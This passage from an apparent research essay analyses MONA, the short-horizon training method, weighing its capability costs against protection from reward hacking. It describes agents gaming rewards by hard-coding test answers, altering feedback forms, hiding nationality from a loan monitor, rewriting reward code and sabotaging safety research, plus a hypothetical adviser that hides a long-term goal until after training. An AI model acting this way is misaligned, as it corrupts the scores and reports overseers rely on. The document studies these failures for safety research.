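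This differs from reward hacking, which can happen even when the agent's model is perfect, because the fault is in the reward. But it means some of the foresight MONA gives up may not have been worth much. Cheng and colleagues' *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021) combines short-horizon training with a guiding estimate of future value. Farquhar and colleagues describe this approach as formally similar to MONA, but it is meant to improve exploration and learning, and the paper does not mention hacking.

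### How accurate the approval has to be

Farquhar and colleagues tested inaccurate approval in the Camera Dropbox puzzle by adding random noise to the perfect overseer's scores. They then trained agents with credit horizons from one step to the full 50.

As the noise in the scores grew, agents needed a longer horizon to perform well. Each move carries a penalty of 0.01, so a position one move closer to the goal is worth only about 0.01 more, and noise can easily hide that difference. In one comparison, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.9. An agent with a longer horizon can make up for inaccurate scores by learning from the reward for the box itself.

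Even with large noise, Farquhar and colleagues found a horizon that gave strong performance without camera-blocking. They conclude that foresight can be inaccurate and still work. This is encouraging, but the horizon has to be long enough to overcome the overseer's errors and too short to reward camera-blocking, and that range shrinks as the overseer gets worse.

Random noise is probably also less harmful than a real overseer's mistakes. A person who likes flattery will overrate it every time, so averaging their ratings won't remove the error.

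Farquhar and colleagues also tried removing approval. Agents then needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but they hacked less than agents with very noisy approval. Bad approval can therefore be worse for safety than none, presumably because it sometimes gives a high score to a move that helps block the camera.

Learned approval did much worse than perfect approval in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. The best calibrated run reached only 11.9% intended behaviour, with no hacking. Its average true return was −0.363, compared with −0.5 for an agent that wanders until time runs out, so it had learned very little.

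These figures don't show how much capability is lost by using learned approval, because the run had only about 0.15% of the original experiment's training. A fair comparison would use the same small amount of training with perfect approval. Most of the configurations also had only one run each, and the overseer was a simple classifier. Heath suggests that the overseer's scores may have been too weak to teach any coherent behaviour, good or bad. If so, we can't draw conclusions about the method's safety or capability from the absence of hacking or the low success rate.

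The capability lost to a short horizon is difficult to measure even in a full-length experiment, because an agent's recorded reward includes whatever it gained by hacking. In the loan task, for example, all of ordinary RL's advantage over MONA came from using nationality. To measure the loss, a developer needs a measure of quality that isn't used in training, but anyone with a good, affordable one might prefer to train on it.

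### Move 37

Go has no faulty reward to exploit, so any reward an agent gives up there is a real loss. Farquhar and colleagues concede that an agent trained with MONA would find it difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce Move 37, AlphaGo's baffling move against Lee Sedol.

The theorem about experts helps explain why. A MONA agent can play a move that no expert would have considered, as long as experts like the resulting position. Move 37 failed this weaker test too, because top players saw the position and still thought it was bad. Christiano's approval-directed agent has the same limit, since it plays the moves its overseer considers good.

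A developer can raise the limit by spending more on the overseer. A prediction market or a research team can spend far longer on a score than the agent spends on its decision, because the scoring happens during training. An explanation from the agent might also have led the overseer to approve Move 37, but explaining gives the agent a chance to persuade the overseer, which makes single-step hacking more likely.

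Filan has proposed testing this in Go. The rules determine who wins, so a difference in playing strength between agents trained with MONA and with ordinary RL would measure lost capability, with no hacking to affect the result. Researchers could, for example, take approval scores from amateurs, professionals and professionals with more time to think, and see how far a MONA agent surpasses each group. They would have to avoid scores from modern Go programs, which learn their judgement from the results of games. With those scores, the experiment would measure how well MONA can copy what ordinary RL had already discovered.

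A strong result in Go would not show how much MONA reduces capability in business or scientific research, where experts may be much worse at judging unfamiliar situations.

### Why step scores can help on long tasks

Go programs can play millions of games, so even a weak link between an early move and the final result eventually becomes detectable. Most long tasks don't offer that many attempts. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) calculates how far back a final result can be informative about earlier steps. It compares a reasoning model to a factory where a product passes through many stages and is tested only at the end.

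In his model, each later stage blurs the difference between a good early step and a bad one. Let η be the share of the signal that survives each stage, Δ² the strength of the signal at the start, and n the number of finished items. Beyond a distance of roughly

ln(n·Δ²) / ln(1/η)

stages from the end, the final results contain too little information to judge a step reliably. With 10,000 items, Δ² = 0.2 and η = 0.85, the limit is about 47 stages. With η = 0.9, it is about 72.

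More data extends the limit very slowly. At η = 0.85, doubling the number of items adds about four stages, and reaching ten stages further back takes about five times as many items. Running several attempts in parallel from the same point also has limited value because the results tend to be correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of attempts provides no more information than ten independent ones.

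Emadi uses this to explain a known problem in training language models, where value networks (which estimate the chance of eventual success) often give nearly the same estimate for every early step. Under his assumptions, no better estimate is possible from the data, so a developer has to add checks along the way. If every stage blurs the signal equally, even spacing is best.

A short horizon therefore seems to sacrifice less capability on very long tasks, where ordinary RL can't make good use of a final result that carries almost no information about the first hundred steps. It may also add less protection, since ordinary RL would have equal trouble reinforcing a hack whose effects fade. But some hacks have effects that last. An altered form gives full marks no matter what the agent does next, so its signal may reach the end of the episode almost intact while the effects of honest early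 work fade.

Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested local credit in *Breaking the Long Horizon* by training language models to write long reports one segment at a time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each segment on how well it followed the outline, fitted the preceding text and addressed the question, without seeing later segments. Each segment got credit only for its own score. This closely resembles MONA, though the researchers' aim was better writing. In the comparison condition, the model received one score for the finished report.

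The results on DeepResearch Bench, a test of research reports scored from 0 to 100, favoured local credit for all three models:

| Model | Before training | One score per report | One score per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.49 | 33.42 | 35.61 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.85 | 36.03 | 38.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.09 | 27.60 | 31.16 |

Some of this gain could come from more detailed scoring rather than the shorter horizon. To separate the two, Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with the same kind of segment scores but gave every segment credit for their total. That model scored 34.16, compared with 35.61 for local credit. So more than half of the improvement over a single score appeared only when they also made the credit local.

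Local credit worked only when the evaluator scored the right qualities. When Xu and colleagues removed the score for relevance to the question, Qwen3-32B fell to 35.03, slightly below its score before any training. Performance also depended on segment size. In a separate comparison on Qwen3-8B, it rose from 34.26 with two segments per report to 36.95 with six, then fell to 33.20 with eight. Very large segments hid local mistakes, and very small ones probably made the whole report less coherent.

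The same evaluator trained the models and scored the finished versions, so the models may have learned its particular preferences. A different evaluator ranked the methods in the same order, and so did human readers, who gave local credit an average rank of 1.84 out of three, against 2.41 for whole-report training and 2.72 for the untrained model. The improvement therefore seems real. But the experiment can't show whether local credit prevented any manipulation, because a model writing a report from supplied documents has no test to weaken or record to alter.

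### When step scores mislead

Local scores can also teach an agent to avoid a useful action because its benefit comes later. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, studied this with a task where an agent must identify a hidden answer. At each step, the agent can either give up some reward to use a tool that provides evidence, or stop and answer. The task is small enough for a computer to calculate the best policy exactly.

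This invented example has the same structure. An agent must answer whether two switches are in the same position, and each of its tools reads one switch. A correct answer earns 1, multiplied by 0.95 for each tool it has used. Guessing immediately earns 0.5 on average, and reading both switches earns 0.95² = 0.9025.

Now suppose a step's score is the change in the reward the agent could expect if it answered straight afterwards. After reading one switch, the agent still has a 50% chance of being right, but the penalty for using a tool lowers its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.475, so that step scores −0.025. Reading the other switch raises the expected reward to 0.9025 and scores 0.4275. With one-step credit, the agent guesses without reading either switch. With full credit, the first reading gets −0.025 + 0.4275 = 0.4025, so the agent reads both.

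Wu and colleagues found the same difference in trained models. Models trained on the final outcome behaved close to the best policy, while those trained on one-step scores for immediate progress behaved closer to a short-sighted rule that considers only one more tool before answering. The researchers then gradually increased the weight on later progress from 0 to 1. On test cases chosen to distinguish the two policies, the models switched from resembling the short-sighted rule to resembling the best policy at a weight between 0.5 and 0.7. The contrast between outcome training and one-step scores also appeared in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model that was given the task in ordinary language.

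This experiment isn't a test of MONA, because its scores measured immediate progress without any foresight. An overseer who knew that the agent needed both readings would give the first one a high score. The experiment does show how much work that overseer has to do, since they must recognise in advance every action that helps only in combination with a later one.

Wu and colleagues also state that step rewards are harmless when, at every point in the task, any action they make best is also best for the final outcome. They built rewards that meet this condition by adding bonuses that cancel out over the episode, and the trained models stayed close to the best policy. But step rewards that meet the condition also carry over any faults in the outcome reward. If altering the form is the best way to raise the recorded outcome, these step rewards will favour altering it.

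A different problem arises when a task succeeds only if every step is right. Emadi gives the example of a process with 100 steps, each correct 99% of the time. A reward that adds up the step scores would average 99 out of 100, but all 100 steps are correct only about 37% of the time. He suggests starting with the sum, which is easier to learn from, and moving towards a reward for getting every step right as the agent improves.

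Sometimes nobody can judge the steps separately. An odd-looking line in a proof may turn out to be valid in context, and an engineer may be able to test a component only after assembling the machine. Emadi treats a final inspection as necessary in these cases. This is the main reason for developers to keep some outcome credit even when they score every step. It also applies to the adviser, because honest advice can sound discouraging until the client has followed all of it.

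In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,547 papers on long tasks for language-model agents and find that researchers consistently respond to weak outcome signals by adding more detailed feedback on the steps, in both training and evaluation. They warn that the training and evaluation feedback may share assumptions about what counts as progress. If those assumptions are wrong, an agent could learn to satisfy them and still score well in evaluation.

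Their survey also shows that little of this work concerns manipulation. Their first search produced 1,419 relevant papers, but only 10 belonged in a category covering theories of failure, reliability and the oversight of long-running agents, so they had to run a separate search to fill it. The experiments by Xu and Wu and their colleagues are typical, because they compare how well agents perform and give them no way to corrupt the score. They are useful evidence of how much capability agents lose with a short horizon, but they can't show how much manipulation it prevents.

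### When the cost is worth paying

Farquhar and colleagues recommend MONA when outcome measurements are imperfect and developers don't trust their ability to judge an agent's intermediate steps. Where outcomes are reliable, as in Go, a short horizon sacrifices good strategies for very little protection.

Their advice to rely on monitoring and corrections for now depends on somebody noticing that the agent is misbehaving and on the designers finding a correction that doesn't break it. The designers must also be able to switch the agent off and replace it, and all of this must happen before the agent causes serious harm. An agent that handles complicated work in real time could be hard to replace even if it didn't resist. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA may become necessary, though not sufficient, if developers can no longer count on these conditions.

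They also describe a case for using it sooner. A developer may find even rare, disguised failures of one safety property unacceptable, and may have a monitor that can't catch them all. Given their results on loans, they advise against full-horizon RL for any system whose training reward includes a monitor's score, unless the developer can tolerate hidden reasoning. A bank that must not discriminate by nationality couldn't tolerate it, but it might accept a few more bad loans to remove the incentive to hide nationality in a summary.

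A developer who accepts a weaker agent may lose customers to one who doesn't. Ngo similarly doubted whether agents trained by imitation could compete. Competitive pressure could be strong even where MONA produces the better agent, because customers and managers often see only the recorded score. Someone comparing the coding agents by how many of their own tests they passed would have picked the ones that cheated.

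Competition matters less when a short horizon also makes training faster or more stable. In the report-writing experiment, Qwen3-8B reached its target after 4.4 hours of training with local credit, while training on whole reports was still unstable after 5.6 hours. A developer might adopt local credit for that reason alone and get whatever protection comes with it. Developers could also limit the loss of capability by using MONA only where the agent can affect its own evaluation, such as when it writes tests, and ordinary RL for the rest of its work.

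Neither answer covers an agent whose long-range strategies are valuable and whose rare hacks could be disastrous. A developer who trains such an agent with ordinary RL keeps the profits from its best ideas, while much of the harm from a hack may fall on other people. A careful competitor who uses a short horizon gives up those profits and gets only part of the benefit of the added safety. Farquhar and colleagues describe a trade-off between an agent's capacity for new ideas and the strength of the evidence that its actions are beneficial. Companies making this trade-off would probably choose too little safety unless customers, insurers or regulators made all of them meet the same standard.

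## Does short-horizon training produce a short-sighted system?

Training with a one-step credit horizon can produce a system that plans far ahead. The credit horizon describes how the training algorithm assigns reward, while the planning horizon describes how far ahead the trained system looks when it chooses an action. Ngo and Shah disagreed about whether the benefits of myopic training outweighed its drawbacks, but neither expected a short credit horizon to stop a system from thinking far ahead.

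### Why one-step credit can reward planning

Language models first learn by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in existing text. This objective can reward looking ahead, even though it looks short-sighted. For example, a model choosing between "a" and "an" will do better if it has some idea whether the next noun is "tiger" or "orangutan". Farquhar and colleagues point out that models trained this way can write coherent paragraphs, although nobody set out to make them plan.

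Foresight approval gives an agent more reason to plan. Suppose an overseer scores each email by how much it will help close a sale next month. An agent that can predict what the client will do next month will be better at finding the highest-scoring email. Ngo had made this argument, and Shah agreed that short-sighted thinking wasn't among the main benefits of myopic training.

Hubinger cared more about the system's reasoning than about how developers train it. He hoped for a system whose goal depends only on its own output, not on that output's effects. Such a system would have no reason to behave well in training as a means to a later goal.

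Ngo asked what feature of myopic training would favour a system like that. Suppose an overseer is pursuing some goal, and training rewards a system for giving the answers the overseer would give. One system might work out how the overseer would pursue the goal and copy that, while another might pursue the goal directly. Both could give the same answers and so get the same scores.

Hubinger still thought the difference mattered. A faithful copy would reproduce the overseer's odd habits, while a system trying to reduce its total error over many episodes might give simpler answers now to make its later work easier. That is a good reason to want the faithful copy, but it doesn't explain how one-step credit would produce it. Hubinger found it plausible that far-sighted training could produce short-sighted thinking, so he didn't think the training horizon determined whether a system would be short-sighted.

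### Goals that training never rewarded

In his interview with Lindner, Filan said a model may behave badly because training rewarded the behaviour, or because the model started out inclined towards it and was never corrected. Lindner agreed that MONA is mostly about the first cause.

Farquhar and colleagues say the same about MONA. It removes RL's incentive for multi-step hacks, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained system won't attempt them. They write that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", it may pursue hacks that its RL training did not directly encourage.

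Two hypothetical adviser models go through the same training with one-step credit. The first gives whatever advice the overseer will score highest. The second has the goal of having as many clients as possible depend on it in five years, and it has inferred that developers keep advisers with high scores. As long as both give the same advice, they get the same scores, so the scores don't lead the training algorithm to favour either one. The second adviser's plan can therefore survive training and begin after release.

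One-step credit does discourage a long plan that lowers approval now. If the second adviser starts altering feedback forms during training, the overseer's low scores will weaken the habit. But one-step credit doesn't discourage a plan whose early steps look as good as honest work, or one that the system postpones until training is over.

This limits the scope of another passage in the MONA paper, which says that an agent may "know" how to carry out an undetectable hack but will not "choose" it, because it doesn't "care" about the returns from later actions. That is true of an agent that wants exactly what its training objective measures, but a model with a character of its own may want something else.

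Far-sighted approval might even help create long-term goals. In a report on AI systems that fake good behaviour during training to gain power, Joe Carlsmith argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the training episode. He includes cases where the training episodes are short but are meant to produce long-term optimization. MONA comes close to this because its overseer rewards each action for its long-run usefulness. Rewarding only small, obviously useful steps would make this less of a worry, but would probably produce a less capable agent.

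Developers also shouldn't expect a system to adopt short-term goals when it learns that its training used a short horizon. Ngo thought that an agent able to understand its own training would already have most of its goals, and that people were similar in that they didn't give up their goals when they learned about evolution. He called this part of his argument speculative.

### A selection loop around short-sighted learners

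The training process can also reintroduce a long horizon, even if nobody changes how credit is assigned. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* by adding a selection loop to learners that worked as intended without one.

"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" is about systems that change the data they will later receive. A news recommender, for example, can become more accurate by getting better at predicting clicks or by changing its readers until they are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to change readers "hidden" if the learner would not act on it, no matter how capable and well trained it was. A short horizon is one way to hide this incentive, and they asked what might reveal it again.

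The selection loop is called population-based training. Many learners train side by side. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, the loop compares their performance, replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Then training resumes.

One of their tests adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In their version, the agent plays against its own previous action, which it can't see.

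| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns the agent 0.5 more now, whatever it did last time. But cooperating adds 1 to the next reward, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5. The learners had a discount rate of zero, so they should have defected. Cooperation is the warning sign in this test because it means an agent is giving up reward now for reward later.

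Learners trained with a standard policy gradient method almost never settled on cooperation without the selection loop. With it, they often did, provided the population was large and the interval short. A large population is more likely to contain a few unusually cooperative learners, and short intervals give the loop more chances to copy them. The rewards and the learners' own credit horizon were the same in both cases. The loop ranked learners by their reward at the last step of each interval, which favored steady cooperators, who were getting 0, over steady defectors, who were getting −0.5.

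A second test used prediction instead of a game. The learner predicted two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so zero was the best prediction for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removed the randomness from the other at the next step. If the first number has a variance of 1, a prediction just above 0.5 raises its expected squared error from 1 to about 1.25. The smaller error at the next step makes up for this if the other number normally varies enough. Ordinary training did not produce this strategy, but selection in large populations did.

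Selection had an effect even when it happened after every step, which a longer horizon can't explain. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the loop was also picking up a correlation, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago too and is now receiving the benefit. To separate the two explanations, they replaced the loop with one that maximized total reward over the interval. Cooperation then appeared only for intervals longer than one step.

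To isolate the correlation, they used Q-learning with a discount rate of zero and no outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time. Because it tended to repeat its actions, it was largely comparing cooperation after cooperation, worth 0, with defection after defection, worth −0.5. This required a contrived starting point, and the agent always learned to defect without something like it. The result still shows that setting the discount rate to zero doesn't guarantee that a learner responds only to the immediate effects of its actions. Similarly, an adviser that often alters forms will often work on forms it has already altered. If the training data don't record the earlier changes, the high scores may seem to result from its latest action.

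The researchers also tried a remedy, context swapping, in which learners move between copies of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then passes the benefit to whichever learner arrives next, so selection no longer favours cooperation. This reduced cooperation almost to the level without selection, but with ten learners and an interval of one step, cooperation still reached 20% in some cases.

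The remedy failed in a more realistic test, a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. The recommender learned to predict which article a reader would click. Showing an article at the top made that type of reader more interested in its topic, and types that liked what they saw used the service more. Selecting among 20 recommenders for accuracy made accuracy rise faster, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The audience typically narrowed to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps.

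Krueger and colleagues built the influence on readers into the simulation, so the result can't show how much real news services change their audiences. It does show that selection can add to the change. Selection did so only at accuracies above 60%. Below that, the recommenders under selection caused less change than the others, so a test on weak systems could have missed the problem.

### Choosing between finished versions

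Krueger and colleagues group methods for choosing models and settings with population-based training. But they tested only automatic loops, and population-based training is an unusually strong one because it copies the learners' parameters directly, many times in a run. A company that trains a few versions and releases the best applies much less selection pressure, but still in the same direction if "best" means the best results over a month.

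Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of the adviser with one-step credit and foresight approval (the figures are invented). Nineteen never touch the feedback form, and their clients record an average score of 0.70. The twentieth happens to alter one form in ten. Its recorded average is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.73, although the true value of its advice is 0.63. With enough clients, the developer can measure the difference reliably and will choose the version that tampers.

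If this happens once, the harm is limited to one form in ten. But if the developer starts 20 more versions from the winner each month, tampering can increase from round to round. Training pushes against tampering between selections, because the overseer gives it a low score. Krueger's results suggest that the outcome depends on how many versions compete and how much training each gets before the next comparison.

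OpenAI made a broadly similar choice when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o after good results with users, despite its testers' doubts. This was one decision based on short-term evidence, but it shows how easily developers can let user data determine which version they keep.

A developer could avoid the problem by choosing versions on foresight scores alone, but would then lose the best chance to discover that the overseer overrates flattery. It seems better to keep the long-run results and check the chosen version in a way it can't influence. In the example, calling 50 clients of the twentieth version would probably reveal a few whose form didn't match their opinion.

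### What counts as one step

One-step credit blocks only hacks that take more than one step, so a developer can weaken the protection by making steps longer. In the interview with Filan, Lindner advises choosing the largest step in which the model can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. He would choose the step size partly by thinking through possible threats and partly by testing how well the overseer judges work of different lengths. Better tools for the overseer would allow longer steps.

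He gave the example of a research agent. Instead of letting it work for a day and grading the result, a developer might let it work for an hour and judge whether its approach is good. This is more practical than scoring every web request, but an hour is much longer than a step as the MONA paper defines it, where each response from the environment ends a step. A current agent can make many tool calls in an hour and read the response to each. If all of those calls share one score, training can reinforce an early call for its effect on later ones.

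For a coding agent, the choice of unit decides which exploits can pay off:

| The agent gets one score for | Exploits that fit inside the step |
|---|---|
| One reply or tool call | Hard-coding the expected answers |
| An hour of work | The same, plus writing easy tests and then passing them |
| The whole task | The same, plus any tampering that affects the final evaluation |

The hack that MONA prevented in the coding experiment took two short steps. It would fit comfortably into Lindner's hour.

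When the whole task counts as one step, MONA and ordinary RL are almost the same. In the adviser example, the single score would combine the overseer's approval with the recorded outcome, as ordinary RL did when it used both signals. Tampering would again score the same as honest advice, and would score higher if the client filled in the form twice. The short horizon would then stop the agent only from preparing for its next task.

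The overseer does benefit from being able to read the whole record of the task before scoring it. If they notice the altered form, they can give the run a very low score. But this safeguard works only if they notice the change, and MONA was meant to give some protection even when nobody does.

Reading the record is also slow. At about three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need six and a half hours to read one of the 131,000-token software-repair runs that Zhang describes, but only about six minutes to read a single turn. Scoring every turn separately saves no time, but the developer can score a sample of turns instead, whereas a fair score for the whole run requires a person or a model to read all of it.

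Steps can also be too small, since an overseer can't sensibly say how useful one line of code or one mouse click will be. Farquhar and colleagues add that several short steps can be harder to evaluate than one step of the same total length, because the agent can change course after each response. For a very capable agent, there may be no step size that is both large enough for an overseer to judge sensibly and small enough to be safe.

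Reasoning models make the boundary harder to draw. They write long reasoning before they answer, and by the paper's definition all of it belongs to one step because the environment hasn't responded yet. But Lindner thinks strange content in the reasoning could work as a multi-step hack if it helps the model earn a high reward at the end. Scoring each part of the reasoning for how good it looks might remove the strange content, or might teach the model to hide it, as the agents in the loan task learned to hide nationality.

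### When small hacks teach larger ones

Farquhar and colleagues accept that single-step hacks will remain under MONA, partly because they expect these to be less dangerous and easier to fix. This expectation is less reassuring if a system rewarded for small hacks becomes more willing to attempt large ones.

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave early evidence of this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained language models on a series of tasks that could be gamed, beginning with flattery of a user's political views. On a later task not used for training, the models in rare cases rewrote the code that calculated their own reward. The setting was artificial and made the opportunity easy to find.

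Anthropic's 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* came closer to normal practice. The researchers gave a model information about possible hacks and trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training process. Once the model had learned to cheat on those tasks, it also behaved worse in unrelated tests, including by trying to sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting greatly reduced this wider misbehavior, even though the model kept cheating. The lesson the model learned from a rewarded hack therefore seems to depend on how the training presented the hack, as well as on the reward.

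Neither study compared credit horizons, so they can't show whether MONA would reduce this kind of spread. MONA might reduce it by rewarding fewer hacks. But hard-coding test answers is a single-step hack, and one-step credit reinforces it as readily as ordinary RL does. If that teaches a model to look for ways around evaluations in general, the model may later try a multi-step hack that its training never rewarded.

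A system's attempts to learn how it is scored can have serious effects outside an experiment. OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked.
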